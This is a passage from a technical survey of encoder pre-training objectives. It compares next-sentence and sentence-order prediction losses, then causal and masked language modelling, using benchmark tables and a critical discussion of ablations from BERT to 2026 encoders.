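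The SOP negative contains the same words as the positive, so the topic gives no clue. The classifier has to use other evidence, such as the fact that "our carriage" makes more sense once the text has mentioned a train. But articles often introduce people by their full names and use surnames or pronouns afterwards, so a classifier could learn to order many pairs from these shallow cues without following the events.

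### Why NSP rewards topic more than order

Lan and colleagues argue that NSP mixes topic prediction with coherence prediction, and that topic prediction is easier to learn and overlaps more with what the model already learns from MLM.

Let P(X, Y) be the probability that segment X appears in the corpus with Y directly after it, and P(X) the probability of X on its own. NSP positives follow P(X, Y), and negatives roughly follow P(X)·P(Y), because the two documents are unrelated. The best possible classifier therefore gives these odds that Y came next:

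P(X, Y) / (P(X)·P(Y))

For SOP, the best possible odds that the segments are in their original order are

P(X, Y) / P(Y, X)

Suppose P(X, Y) = P(X)·P(Y)·t·o(X, Y), where t is the boost from a shared topic and is the same in both orders, while o(X, Y) depends on the order. The NSP odds are then t·o(X, Y). In the SOP odds, t cancels, leaving o(X, Y)/o(Y, X).

Suppose, for illustration, that t is 500 and o is 2 for the original order of the travel passage and 0.5 for the swapped order. On the NSP positive, a classifier that uses both topic and order gives odds of 1,000 to 1, for a loss of about 0.001, and one that uses only topic gives odds of 500 to 1, for a loss of about 0.002. On the SOP positive, a classifier that uses order gives odds of 4 to 1, for a loss of 0.22, and one that uses only topic gives even odds, for a loss of 0.69. Learning to use order therefore lowers the loss by 0.001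 in NSP and by 0.47 in SOP.

Devlin and colleagues report that BERT reached 97 to 98 per cent accuracy on NSP. At that accuracy, the encoder makes few errors from which it could learn about order.

### BERT's ablation and RoBERTa's reply

To test whether NSP helped, Devlin and colleagues trained a second BERT-base without it, using the same data and settings. Accuracy fell most on QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, from 88.4 to 84.9 per cent. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4 to 83.9 per cent, and SQuAD 1.1 F1 fell from 88.5 to 87.9. Scores on paraphrase detection and sentiment changed by 0.2 points or less. These results fit the purpose of NSP fairly well, since QNLI, MNLI and SQuAD all require a model to relate two pieces of text.

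Liu and colleagues got a different result with RoBERTa's training code. They trained base-size models on BERT's text in four input formats and reported median results over five random seeds.

| Input | NSP loss | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI | Sentiment | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of segments | yes | 90.4 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 92.9 | 64.2 |
| Pairs of single sentences | yes | 88.7 | 76.2 | 82.9 | 92.1 | 63.0 |
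| Packed full sentences, crossing into the next document | no | 90.4 | 79.1 | 84.7 | 92.5 | 64.8 |
| Text from a single document | no | 90.6 | 79.7 | 84.7 | 92.7 | 65.6 |

The two paired formats have the same loss, but the one that uses single sentences does worse on every test, by 2.5 points on SQuAD 2.0, so the input matters too. Liu and colleagues suggest that inputs this short keep the model from learning long-range dependencies. Text from a single document also does better than text packed across documents, by 0.8 points on RACE, which suggests that unrelated text does some harm. Liu and colleagues still chose the packed format for RoBERTa because keeping documents apart produces sequences of uneven length, which makes batch sizes vary.

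A model pre-trained on single-document text without NSP scores 1.4 points higher on RACE and 0.7 higher on MNLI than one pre-trained on segment pairs, but 0.2 lower on sentiment. Liu and colleagues conclude that removing the NSP loss matches or slightly improves performance, which contradicts Devlin and colleagues. To explain the conflict, they suggest that the BERT ablation may have removed only the loss and kept the paired input. Half of the ablated model's sequences would then still have joined text from two unrelated documents.

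If Devlin and colleagues removed the next-sentence loss but kept the paired input, their experiment tested the effect of the loss alone. Liu and colleagues changed the loss and the input format together, comparing paired input with the loss to continuous text without it. None of the four formats in RoBERTa's experiment has paired input without the loss, so the table can't show how much each change contributed.

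Sequence length also differed. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on sequences of 128 tokens for 90 per cent of its updates, so each segment in a pair had about 64 tokens on average. Liu and colleagues used sequences of up to 512 tokens throughout. Splitting a sequence in two therefore leaves far less context in each segment at BERT's shorter length.

### XLNet and SpanBERT

XLNet, the encoder that predicts tokens in shuffled orders, kept BERT's paired input. *XLNet* (2019) tests adding the NSP loss to the base model. RACE accuracy rose from 66.66 to 66.76 per cent, but SQuAD 2.0 F1 fell from 80.98 to 79.83. The comparison changed only the loss, as the BERT ablation probably did. Adding the loss showed no consistent benefit, so the large XLNet was trained on segment pairs without it. XLNet differs from BERT in its token-level objective and in carrying over information from earlier segments,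 so the result may not apply to MLM encoders.

*SpanBERT* (Joshi, Chen and colleagues, 2019) retrained BERT-large on the original BERT's training text, once with NSP on pairs of segments and once without NSP on single segments of up to 512 tokens.

| Test | Segment pairs with NSP | Continuous text, no NSP |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| Five other question-answering sets (average F1) | 78.6 | 79.7 |
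| Coreference (F1) | 78.3 | 78.8 |
| Relations between two entities in a sentence (F1) | 67.5 | 70.1 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 58.6 | 63.5 |
| Small entailment dataset (RTE) | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| GLUE average | 81.1 | 81.7 |

The model trained on continuous text scores higher on nearly every test, with the largest gains on single-sentence tests. The exception is RTE, where the model with NSP scores 2.6 points higher. NSP was meant to help with entailment tasks like RTE, but RTE has only 2,500 training examples, and its scores vary a good deal between runs.

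Joshi and colleagues suggest that the overall result may occur because the model benefits from longer contexts, or because unrelated text from another document adds noise to masked-word prediction. They also state that the BERT ablation still used two half-length segments, which Liu and colleagues had only suspected. Like RoBERTa's, their own experiment cannot isolate the effect of removing NSP, because the model without NSP also received different input.

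### The paired input without the loss

*On Losses for Modern Language Models* (Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz, 2020) compares three versions of BERT-base: one trained with MLM on continuous text, one with MLM and NSP, and a "split" version with BERT's paired input but no NSP loss. Each processed 10 billion tokens in sequences of 128.

Splitting the input clearly lowered GLUE scores, most of all on the inference tasks MNLI, QNLI and RTE. Adding the NSP loss to the split input recovered part of the drop on those tasks, especially early in training, but the benefit then levelled off. On the other GLUE tasks, the NSP loss did not help and may have hurt. The model trained on continuous text kept improving throughout training, while both models with split input gained less and less.

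Differences in input format account for most of the dispute. Devlin and colleagues found that the NSP loss helps with natural language inference when the input is already split, and Liu and colleagues found that switching to continuous text helps more. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz suggest that split input without a label hinders the encoder because it has no signal for which texts belong together. The NSP label would then mainly fix a problem that its own input format creates. XLNet's mixed result is harder to explain this way.

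They also repeated the pre-training five times, which is rare in this literature. The MLM models averaged 78.1 on GLUE and the models with NSP averaged 77.5, with standard deviations of about 0.2, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In their main comparison, which uses one run of each, the gap is 1.3 points rather than 0.6, so a comparison of single runs can evidently be off by more than half a point.

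The experiment used sequences of only 128 tokens, so it closely resembles most of BERT's training but is less similar to RoBERTa's. Splitting a 128-token sequence in half leaves a masked word with about 64 tokens of reliable context. The penalty may well be smaller when each half has 256 tokens.

### ALBERT's cross-test

If NSP is weak because models can solve it by topic, a task that holds the topic constant should work better. Lan and colleagues tested this by training three ALBERT-base models, one with MLM alone, one with MLM and NSP, and one with MLM and SOP. They measured each model's accuracy on all three training tasks, using text from the development sets of SQuAD and RACE.

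| Added loss | MLM accuracy | NSP accuracy | SOP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| NSP | 54.5 | 90.5 | 52.0 |
| SOP | 54.0 | 78.9 | 86.5 |

The NSP model does well on NSP but no better than guessing on SOP. The SOP model does well on both, although it was never trained on pairs from different documents. Lan and colleagues conclude that NSP ends up modelling only topic shift. They think the SOP model can partly solve NSP because unrelated segments, like swapped ones, lack the signs of a normal continuation.

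The scores show that a classifier can succeed at NSP without distinguishing the original order from a swapped one, but they don't show whether the NSP model's vectors contain information about order. Lan and colleagues probably tested each model with its existing classifier rather than training a new one on its vectors. The model with neither loss scored 52.4 per cent on NSP, which would be surprisingly low for a newly trained classifier, since even simple vectors are usually enough to distinguish a text about trains from one about tomatoes. An NSP classifier is trained without swapped pairs, and both kinds of SOP example consist of text from one document. It would therefore label almost all of them "next" and score about 50 per cent, however much information about order the vectors contained. A probe trained to detect order from the frozen vectors would be a fairer test.

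After fine-tuning, the models scored as follows.

| Added loss | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI | Sentiment | RACE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | 78.1 | 81.5 | 89.9 | 61.7 | 79.0 |
| NSP | 88.4 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 91.1 | 62.3 | 79.2 |
| SOP | 89.3 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 90.3 | 64.0 | 80.1 |

SOP has the best average and leads on every task except sentiment. Its largest gains over the model with no added loss are 2.3 points on RACE and 1.9 on SQuAD 2.0, which both use multi-sentence passages. NSP's small advantage over no added loss comes from sentiment, a single-sentence task. Excluding sentiment, NSP and no added loss both average 76.2, and SOP averages 77.6.

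Some of SOP's lead over NSP could come from the input. Every SOP pair comes from a single document, whereas half of the NSP pairs mix two, so the SOP model always has related text to help it predict masked words. Its MLM accuracy was no higher, at 54.0 per cent against 54.5 for the NSP model, but Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz found that splitting the context clearly hurts performance. The comparison with no added loss is also uncertain, because Lan and colleagues describe that condition as "XLNet- and RoBERTa-style", and XLNet trained on pairs of segments while RoBERTa trained on continuous text.

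The experiment covers only ALBERT-base, which has few parameters because its layers share them, so it may benefit more from explicit training on sentence order than a larger model would. Lan and colleagues also don't report how the results of this comparison vary between pre-training seeds. The ALBERT-base configuration with SOP scores 82.0 on MNLI here but 81.6 elsewhere in the paper, a difference about as large as the benefit of SOP on that task. The gains on RACE and SQuAD 2.0 are large enough to be more convincing.

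### Three labels instead of two

*StructBERT* (Wang, Bi et al., 2019) combined NSP and SOP. The encoder learned to decide whether the second segment follows the first, precedes it or comes from another document, with each case making up a third of the examples. In the travel passage, it has to distinguish the night on the train from the tomatoes, as in NSP, and decide which part of the journey came first, as in SOP.

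StructBERT's second new task trains the encoder to restore the order of three neighbouring words. Wang and colleagues removed each task in turn and averaged the results over eight runs.

| Model | Grammaticality | Sentiment | MNLI | SNLI | Duplicate questions | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StructBERT-base | 85.8 | 92.9 | 85.4 | 91.5 | 91.1 | 90.6 |
| Without the word task | 81.7 | 92.7 | 85.2 | 91.6 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
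| Without the sentence task | 84.9 | 92.9 | 84.1 | 91.1 | 90.5 | 89.1 |
| BERT-base | 80.9 | 92.7 | 84.1 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 88.5 |

SNLI, like MNLI, is a dataset of premises and hypotheses. Removing the sentence task lowered scores by 1.3 points on MNLI and 1.5 on SQuAD but did not change the sentiment score. The second and last rows allow a more direct comparison with NSP, because neither model has the word task and they differ mainly in how many labels their sentence task has. The model with the three-way task scores 1.1 points higher on MNLI and 1.8 points higher on SQuAD.

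The task therefore seems to improve on next-sentence prediction, but its input is also better, because only a third of its pairs combine text from different documents. The eight runs were probably all fine-tuned from one pre-trained model, since pre-training a single model took 38 hours on 64 processors.

### Fourteen added losses

Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz put the three-way task, SOP and 12 other tasks through one procedure. They trained BERT-base on MLM plus one added loss at a time, always for 10 billion tokens. Seven of the tasks are at the level of sentences:

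| Sentence-level task added to MLM | GLUE average | Grammaticality (CoLA) | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8 | 51.5 | 86.7 | 60.6 |
| NSP | 77.5 | 48.3 | 86.0 | 58.1 |
| Sentence order (SOP) | 79.1 | 44.1 | 89.2 | 66.1 |
| Next, previous or unrelated | 79.0 | 42.2 | 88.9 | 68.2 |
| Next, elsewhere in the document or unrelated | 78.7 | 47.7 | 87.8 | 62.5 |
| Corrupted sentence or not | 78.0 | 46.6 | 87.6 | 59.2 |
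| Match a segment to the words of its neighbour | 80.0 | 55.1 | 88.4 | 59.2 |
| Pick the continuation from the batch | 80.3 | 55.6 | 88.7 | 63.5 |

SOP and the three-way task beat NSP by about 1.5 points, which supports the results of Lan and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues on that comparison. Their advantage over plain MLM is less clear. The paper's abstract lists both among the tasks that outperform MLM, but SOP's gain is 0.3 points, below the paper's own threshold of two standard deviations (about 0.55). The true gain may be larger, because the MLM baseline in this table scored higher than any of the five repeated runs.

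The average hides a trade-off between tasks. SOP raised scores on RTE by 5.5 points and QNLI by 2.5, both tasks about pairs of texts, but lowered the grammaticality score by 7.4. Whether to use SOP therefore depends on whether inference or single-sentence tasks matter more. Lan and colleagues did not include grammaticality in their comparison, so their average could not have shown such a drop.

The most successful task adapts Quick Thoughts. One half of each batch contains segments and the other half contains their continuations, and the encoder reads each segment and continuation separately. The encoder learns to make a segment's [CLS] vector closer, by cosine similarity, to that of its true continuation than to those of the other candidates. A batch of 128 has 64 candidates, so picking the right one provides up to six bits of information, compared with one for NSP.

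Most of the other candidates come from other documents, so the task largely tests topic. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz suggest that it works by grouping texts on similar topics. Its success suggests that teaching topic does not fully explain why NSP fails. A topic task can help when it is harder than a binary choice and does not splice unrelated text into the input.

Predicting how characteristic a word is of its document was the best token-level loss, scoring 79.4. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz then combined this task with Quick Thoughts, SOP and MLM, and the best combination scored 81.7. After processing 32 billion tokens, it scored 80.1 on the GLUE test set, compared with 76.1 for MLM alone and 79.6 for the released BERT-base, which had processed 137 billion. Every combination they tried included SOP, so its share of the gain is unknown.

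A later replication, *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023), gave SOP less support. It tested whether adding NSP or SOP as a second objective would help an encoder learn more from a small corpus, the British National Corpus, which is about a thirtieth the size of BERT's. NSP did not substantially improve the encoder's sentence representations, and SOP made overall performance worse. The paper recommends against a second objective.

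### Later structural tasks

Some developers took up SOP soon after ALBERT. *BERTje* (2019), which describes a Dutch version of BERT, cites the "demonstrated ineffectiveness" of NSP and replaces it with predicting whether a sentence is the next or the previous one. Baidu's ERNIE 2.0, also from 2019, combined seven tasks, including reordering sentences and estimating how far apart two sentences were. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz point out that its developers did not report the benefit of any single task.

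Others moved sentence-level tasks to a short phase after the main pre-training. In *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers*, Di Liello (2023) further trained pre-trained models, including RoBERTa, ELECTRA, DeBERTa and BART, to recognise whether spans of text came from the same paragraph or document. He chose the tasks to resemble applications such as picking the sentence that answers a question or checking a claim against several pieces of evidence. The extra training improved accuracy on these applications, especially where labelled examples were scarce.

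Di Liello's tasks, like NSP, depend on something close to topic. But two spans from one document usually share a topic, so telling whether they also share a paragraph requires finer distinctions. The gains are evidence that a sentence-level loss can help when it matches the intended use, though they are weaker evidence about general-purpose encoders.

### Encoders of 2025 and 2026

Recent general-purpose encoders have mostly returned to token-level objectives alone. *NeoBERT* (2025) describes an encoder trained only with MLM on about 2.1 trillion tokens. It justifies omitting NSP by citing RoBERTa's finding that dropping it does no harm, and notes that NomicBERT, another recent encoder, was also trained without NSP. *Patent Language Model Pretraining with ModernBERT* (2025) omits NSP because earlier studies, including RoBERTa's, found that it brought minimal improvement. ModernBERT itself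 has no sentence-level loss, and neither do the RTD encoders that Shtopko and colleagues released in November 2026.

The reasons these papers give are about NSP, not SOP. Results for SOP are mixed. Adding it did better than no added loss in ALBERT, about the same in the comparison of 14 tasks, and worse on the British National Corpus. Developers who need good scores on GLUE and SQuAD have little reason to add either loss, but this doesn't show that encoders learn nothing from sentence-level losses.

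Paired input may also do less harm when sequences are longer. Researchers measured its effect on sequences of 128 to 512 tokens, where splitting a sequence removes much of the context. NeoBERT's training ends with sequences of 4,096 tokens. Half of such a sequence is still four times as long as BERT's maximum input, so an encoder could read pairs of segments and lose much less context.

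## Left-to-right prediction and reconstruction compared with masking

A network trained only with causal language modelling (CLM), the objective of GPT-2, usually makes a worse encoder than one trained with masked language modelling (MLM). But since 2025, several teams have found that encoders improve if they are trained with CLM for part of their pre-training and then return to MLM.

### The causal loss

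For a text of T tokens, the CLM loss is

L = −Σ_{t=1}^{T} log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The MLM loss sums the same kind of term, but only over the chosen positions, and each probability depends on the corrupted text on both sides. In the sentence about the storm, a CLM network predicts "train" from "The storm closed the airport on Friday, so we took the night", where "bus" would fit almost as well. An MLM network can also use "to Vienna and slept badly", though another mask may hide "airport".

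Several things therefore change together. For a text of 512 tokens:

| | MLM, 15% of tokens chosen | CLM |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | bidirectional | causal |
| Positions that produce a signal | about 77 | 511 |
| Intact context for each prediction | about 435 tokens, on both sides | 256 tokens on average, all to the left |
| Input | mostly [MASK] at the chosen positions | unaltered text |

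The two losses also train the final vectors differently. In CLM, the vector for "night" is used to predict "train", so training does less to preserve the identity of "night" in that vector. This fits Voita and colleagues' finding that a left-to-right model loses information about the current word towards its top layers.

Comparing GPT-2 with BERT cannot isolate any of these changes, because they all occur at once and GPT-2 was also trained on different text and without next-sentence prediction. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint in *Seq vs Seq* about earlier comparisons of encoders and decoders, which used models with different sizes, architectures, training recipes and data. Testing adds another problem if the researcher leaves GPT-2's causal mask on, because the vector for an early word then cannot reflect later words, whatever the model learned in training.

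### BART's corruptions

BART's denoising objective combines a left-to-right loss with a bidirectional encoder. If x̂ is the corrupted text that the encoder reads, the decoder's loss is

L = −Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}, x̂)

If the corruption destroyed the whole text, the reconstruction loss would become the CLM loss. The decoder can restore text of any length, so the corruption can delete or move tokens as well as mask them. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested five kinds of corruption in *BART*, shown here on "The storm closed the airport. We took the night train. Nobody slept."

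| Corruption | What the encoder reads |
|---|---|
| Token masking | The [MASK] closed the airport. We took the [MASK] train. Nobody slept. |
| Token deletion | The closed the airport. We took the train. Nobody slept. |
| Text infilling | The storm [MASK] airport. We took the night train. [MASK] Nobody slept. |
| Sentence shuffling | Nobody slept. The storm closed the airport. We took the night train. |
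| Document rotation | the night train. Nobody slept. The storm closed the airport. We took |

Text infilling replaces a whole span with a single mask, so the model has to predict how many tokens are missing. Span lengths follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of three. Some spans have length zero, which means a mask is inserted where no tokens are missing.

Lewis and colleagues trained base-size models with these corruptions and with several earlier objectives. All the models were trained on the same books and Wikipedia text for a million updates, but the team adjusted the learning rate and layer normalisation for each objective. In the last column, lower perplexity means better prediction of news summaries.

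| Objective | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | MNLI | Summaries (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLM | 90.0 | 83.5 | 7.06 |
| CLM | 76.7 | 80.1 | 6.56 |
| BART, token masking | 90.4 | 84.1 | 6.10 |
| BART, token deletion | 90.4 | 84.1 | 5.87 |
| BART, text infilling | 90.8 | 84.0 | 5.83 |
| BART, document rotation | 77.2 | 75.3 | 10.59 |
| BART, sentence shuffling | 85.4 | 81.5 | 7.89 |
| BART, infilling and shuffling | 90.8 | 83.8 | 5.41 |

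Causal language modeling (CLM) scores 13.3 points lower than masked language modeling (MLM) on SQuAD and 3.4 points lower on MNLI. Lewis and colleagues attribute the SQuAD result to the missing future context. Their left-to-right model apparently kept its causal mask during fine-tuning, so its score reflects both what it learned in pre-training and the context available to it at test time.

BART with token masking is only 0.4 points ahead of MLM on SQuAD and 0.6 on MNLI, although its loss covers every token of the original. Scoring every position helped much more in Clark and colleagues' experiments with ELECTRA. One likely reason is that BART's decoder can copy the visible tokens, which are always correct under masking, whereas ELECTRA has to decide whether each token has been replaced. The architectures also differ. Lewis and colleagues classify texts with vectors from the top of BART's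 decoder, so their scores do not measure the encoder's vectors alone.

Sentence shuffling works poorly by itself. Adding it to infilling did not help on SQuAD or MNLI, but it lowered perplexity on summaries from 5.83 to 5.41. Lewis and colleagues still used both to pre-train the large BART model, masking 30 per cent of tokens and shuffling every sentence, because they expected a larger model to learn more from the shuffled text.

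The large BART was therefore trained on sentence order, even though its objective has no label for a pair of segments. To restore the passage about the journey, the decoder must predict which sentence comes first. After the first few words of a sentence, it can copy most of the rest, so the training signal about order comes mainly at the start of each sentence. This signal matters for any claim about what BART learned about discourse, and describing BART as trained only to fill gaps leaves it out.

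The large BART model used the same text as RoBERTa and a similar training budget, and scored about the same on most tasks: 89.9 against RoBERTa's 90.2 on MNLI, and 89.2 against 89.4 F1 on SQuAD 2.0. It did worse on grammaticality, scoring 62.8 against 68.0. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz also saw grammaticality scores drop when they added sentence-order prediction to BERT, but BART's different architecture could equally explain its lower score.

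### Encoders trained on the same text with each loss

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, removed most of the differences that complicate a comparison of BERT and GPT-2. They trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters on the same English web text in the same order. A full run took 42,000 updates and covered 100 billion tokens. They then did more than 15,000 fine-tuning runs on 12 datasets, trying six learning rates and five random seeds for each. They fine-tuned every model, including those trained with CLM, with a bidirectional mask, so all of them could read the whole input during the tests.

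The table gives average scores for each type of task, with MLM at four masking rates.

| Task and model size | MLM 20% | MLM 30% | MLM 40% | MLM 50% | CLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, 210M | 85.1 | 85.1 | 84.9 | 85.0 | 82.8 |
| Text classification, 610M | 87.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 83.6 |
| Text classification, 1B | 88.0 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 82.7 |
| Named entities, 210M | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.2 |
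| Named entities, 610M | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 92.7 |
| Named entities, 1B | 92.7 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Question answering, 210M | 51.7 | 51.0 | 49.4 | 48.7 | 39.3 |
| Question answering, 610M | 65.0 | 61.5 | 62.8 | 64.0 | 42.1 |
| Question answering, 1B | 68.4 | 62.0 | 70.3 | 69.6 | 44.5 |
| Retrieval, 210M | 74.7 | 75.6 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 72.8 |
| Retrieval, 610M | 77.0 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 76.2 |
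| Retrieval, 1B | 79.2 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 78.7 |

MLM is clearly better for classification and question answering. The averages exaggerate the gap in question answering because they include ReCoRD, a hard dataset on which the 610M CLM model scored 0.4 F1 and the MLM model with 40 per cent masking scored 39.9. The gap was smaller on SQuAD 1.1, where the CLM model scored 69.4 and the MLM model scored 77.8. On SQuAD 2.0 they scored 56.4 and 70.6, but a model can score about 50 on that dataset by never answering.

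Short fine-tuning may also have hurt the CLM models. Each run had at most 1,000 updates on 32 examples, during which a CLM model had to learn both the task and how to use the words to its right. A score near zero on ReCoRD looks more like a failure to learn the task in time than a sign that the vectors contain nothing useful.

CLM and MLM give nearly equal scores on named entity recognition. At 610M parameters, CLM scores 92.7, while MLM scores 92.2 with 40 per cent masking and 92.8 with 20 per cent. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report that CLM is substantially ahead at this size, but it leads only the model with 40 per cent masking in this comparison. They suggest that recognising a name may require less context from the right than answering a question does.

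### The masking rate

How MLM compares with CLM depends partly on how well the MLM masking rate suits the task. Retrieval scores were highest with 50 per cent masking at all three model sizes. On question answering, the 210M model did best with 20 per cent, while the two larger models did worst with 30 per cent. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues describe the larger models' curves for token-level tasks as U-shaped, but each setting had only one pre-training run, so some of that shape could be due to chance.

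*UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) trained encoders on 1 to 5 trillion tokens, using more for lower masking rates because those take longer to converge. With this longer training, lower rates gave better classification at every model size, contrary to earlier findings that larger models need more masking. Higher rates still gave better retrieval. The 150M-parameter encoder scored 89.5 on GLUE and 43.5 on the BEIR search tasks with 6 per cent masking, compared with 87.5 and 45.0 with 50 per cent. An MLM baseline with a single masking rate will therefore be too weak for one kind of task or the other.

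### An early lead for CLM

CLM learns faster at first. The table gives scores for the 610M models during training, with MLM (40 per cent masking) before the slash and CLM after it.

| Updates | Text classification | Named entities | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 68.2 / 73.6 | 86.8 / 89.5 | 17.0 / 26.9 | 30.6 / 47.8 |
| 5,000 | 72.5 / 78.6 | 89.4 / 91.2 | 27.9 / 34.3 | 54.5 / 65.2 |
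| 10,000 | 81.4 / 80.6 | 91.3 / 92.1 | 38.3 / 38.6 | 66.3 / 71.0 |
| 20,000 | 85.6 / 82.7 | 92.0 / 92.6 | 48.4 / 40.8 | 76.2 / 75.6 |
| 40,000 | 86.4 / 83.5 | 92.0 / 92.7 | 57.9 / 42.0 | 79.3 / 76.1 |

CLM produces 2.5 times as many labels per text as MLM does at this masking rate, which probably explains much of CLM's early lead. But the number of labels can't explain the final ranking. After 20,000 updates, MLM had trained on about as many labels as CLM had after 8,000, yet it already classified texts better than CLM did at any point in the run.

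CLM models' scores also varied less than those of MLM models across fine-tuning learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001, so a developer who can try only a few rates is less likely to get a poor result with a CLM model.

### CLM followed by MLM

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues then combined the two losses, starting with CLM and switching to MLM with a bidirectional mask. These are the results for 610M models after 42,000 updates in total, with 40 per cent masking in the MLM phase:

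| Share of updates with CLM | Text classification | Named entities | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| 25% | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| 50% | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| 75% | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| 100% | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

Using CLM for the first quarter of training gave the best average on every type of task. The paper describes the benefit of combining the losses as consistent, but question answering got worse when CLM took up half or three quarters of training. Scores on ReCoRD varied widely between fine-tuning seeds, but ReCoRD alone doesn't explain the drop, because the model trained with equal shares of CLM and MLM also scored below pure MLM on both versions of SQuAD.

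The baseline may make the gains look larger, because at this size pure MLM did better with 20 per cent masking than with 40 on every task except retrieval. Compared with the best of the four masking rates for each task, the model that used CLM for a quarter of its training is ahead by 2.8 points on question answering and by 0.3 each on classification, named entities and retrieval. A lower masking rate might also have improved the mixed model, although models that began with CLM were less sensitive to the rate in these experiments.

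Even a short MLM phase recovers most of the performance lost through causal training. The model with 75 per cent CLM had only 10,000 MLM updates, but it matched pure MLM on classification and scored 19 points more than pure CLM on question answering. Much of what an encoder learns from CLM therefore seems useful once it has also learned, through further training, to use context from both directions.

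The team also continued training finished models with MLM for another 22,000 updates. The model that had started with CLM reached 88.4 on classification, against 87.5 for the one that had used MLM throughout. It was slightly ahead on named entities and retrieval, and one point behind on question answering. Some developers have already adopted the approach. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), for example, describes a Turkish encoder trained from scratch with CLM and then MLM.

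### Paired encoders and decoders

Weller and colleagues trained for much longer and came to a less favourable conclusion about switching. Their Ettin models are pairs of encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in a pair share the same layers, data and training recipe, and differ only in the objective and the attention mask. Most pairs were trained on about 2 trillion tokens, and the 1B pair on a third of that. The encoders did at least as well as ModernBERT, and the decoders were competitive with other open models of their size, so the recipe does not seem to favour either type of model.

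The team then trained each finished decoder for another 50 billion tokens (about a third as many for the 1B model) with bidirectional attention and masked prediction. In the variant they used, the vector at the position before a masked token predicts that token, as in CLM. The table compares these converted decoders with the original models on MNLI and on MS MARCO, a set of search queries and passages.

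| Size | MNLI: encoder | MNLI: decoder | MNLI: converted decoder | Retrieval: encoder | Retrieval: decoder | Retrieval: converted decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.5 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| 32M | 83.4 | 80.4 | 80.9 | 35.1 | 32.9 | 34.7 |
| 68M | 87.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 38.2 | 36.1 | 37.9 |
| 150M | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 40.0 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| 400M | 91.3 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.4 |
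| 1B | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 43.2 |

Conversion barely changed MNLI scores, and the two largest models got slightly worse. The 400M encoder outscored the 1B decoder both before and after conversion. But on retrieval, conversion closed the whole gap at 17M, nearly all of it at 1B and most of it at the sizes in between. Weller and colleagues conclude that later training on the other objective doesn't make up the difference. That is well supported for MNLI, the only classification task in this comparison, but too strong for retrieval.

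The effects of the first objective also persisted when an encoder was switched to CLM. After 50 billion tokens of CLM, the 150M encoder's MNLI score fell from 89.2 to 86.8, still above the 85.6 of the decoder trained with CLM throughout. On generative tasks, it averaged 43.6, below the decoder's 46.2.

### How the two studies fit together

Weller and colleagues suggest that Gisserot-Boukhlef's results come from short training. They argue that CLM has an advantage with only 100 billion tokens because it learns from every position, and that MLM may catch up later. If so, the benefit of starting with CLM should shrink as training continues. The gain in retrieval from using CLM for a quarter of training shrank from 5.0 points after 12,000 updates to 0.3 after 42,000. But the gain in question answering grew from 2.3 to 5.0 points, and the gain in classification did not shrink. The explanation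 fits retrieval better than the other tasks, though none of these runs used close to 2 trillion tokens.

The studies also differed in how much masked and causal training their models received. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' best schedule used MLM for three quarters of training, compared with about 2 per cent for the Ettin decoders. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues converted a finished CLM model, they used about as many additional tokens as Weller and colleagues did, but masked 40 per cent of them instead of 15. Their model therefore made almost three times as many masked predictions, and it had received far less causal training beforehand.

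Both results can therefore be right. Some CLM early in training may help an encoder, while a brief conversion after 2 trillion tokens of CLM may be too little for classification. Settling the question would require training an encoder on 2 trillion tokens, with CLM for the first quarter, and comparing it with an Ettin encoder.

LFM2.5-Encoder, which *NeoMME* (2026) describes as a converted causal model, shows a similar split between tasks. In Park and colleagues' tests, its 355M version scored higher than the large Ettin encoder on BEIR (47.3 to 45.9) but lower on GLUE (89.2 to 90.8). This is only weak support for the pattern, because these released models differ in data and architecture.

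### Changing the mask without changing the objective

Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues (2026), in *BidirLM*, came closer to separating the effect of the attention mask from that of the objective. They removed the causal mask from two causal models, Gemma3-270M and Qwen3-0.6B, only for fine-tuning. Results improved on token labelling and retrieval but got worse on XNLI (a multilingual version of MNLI) and on rating summaries.

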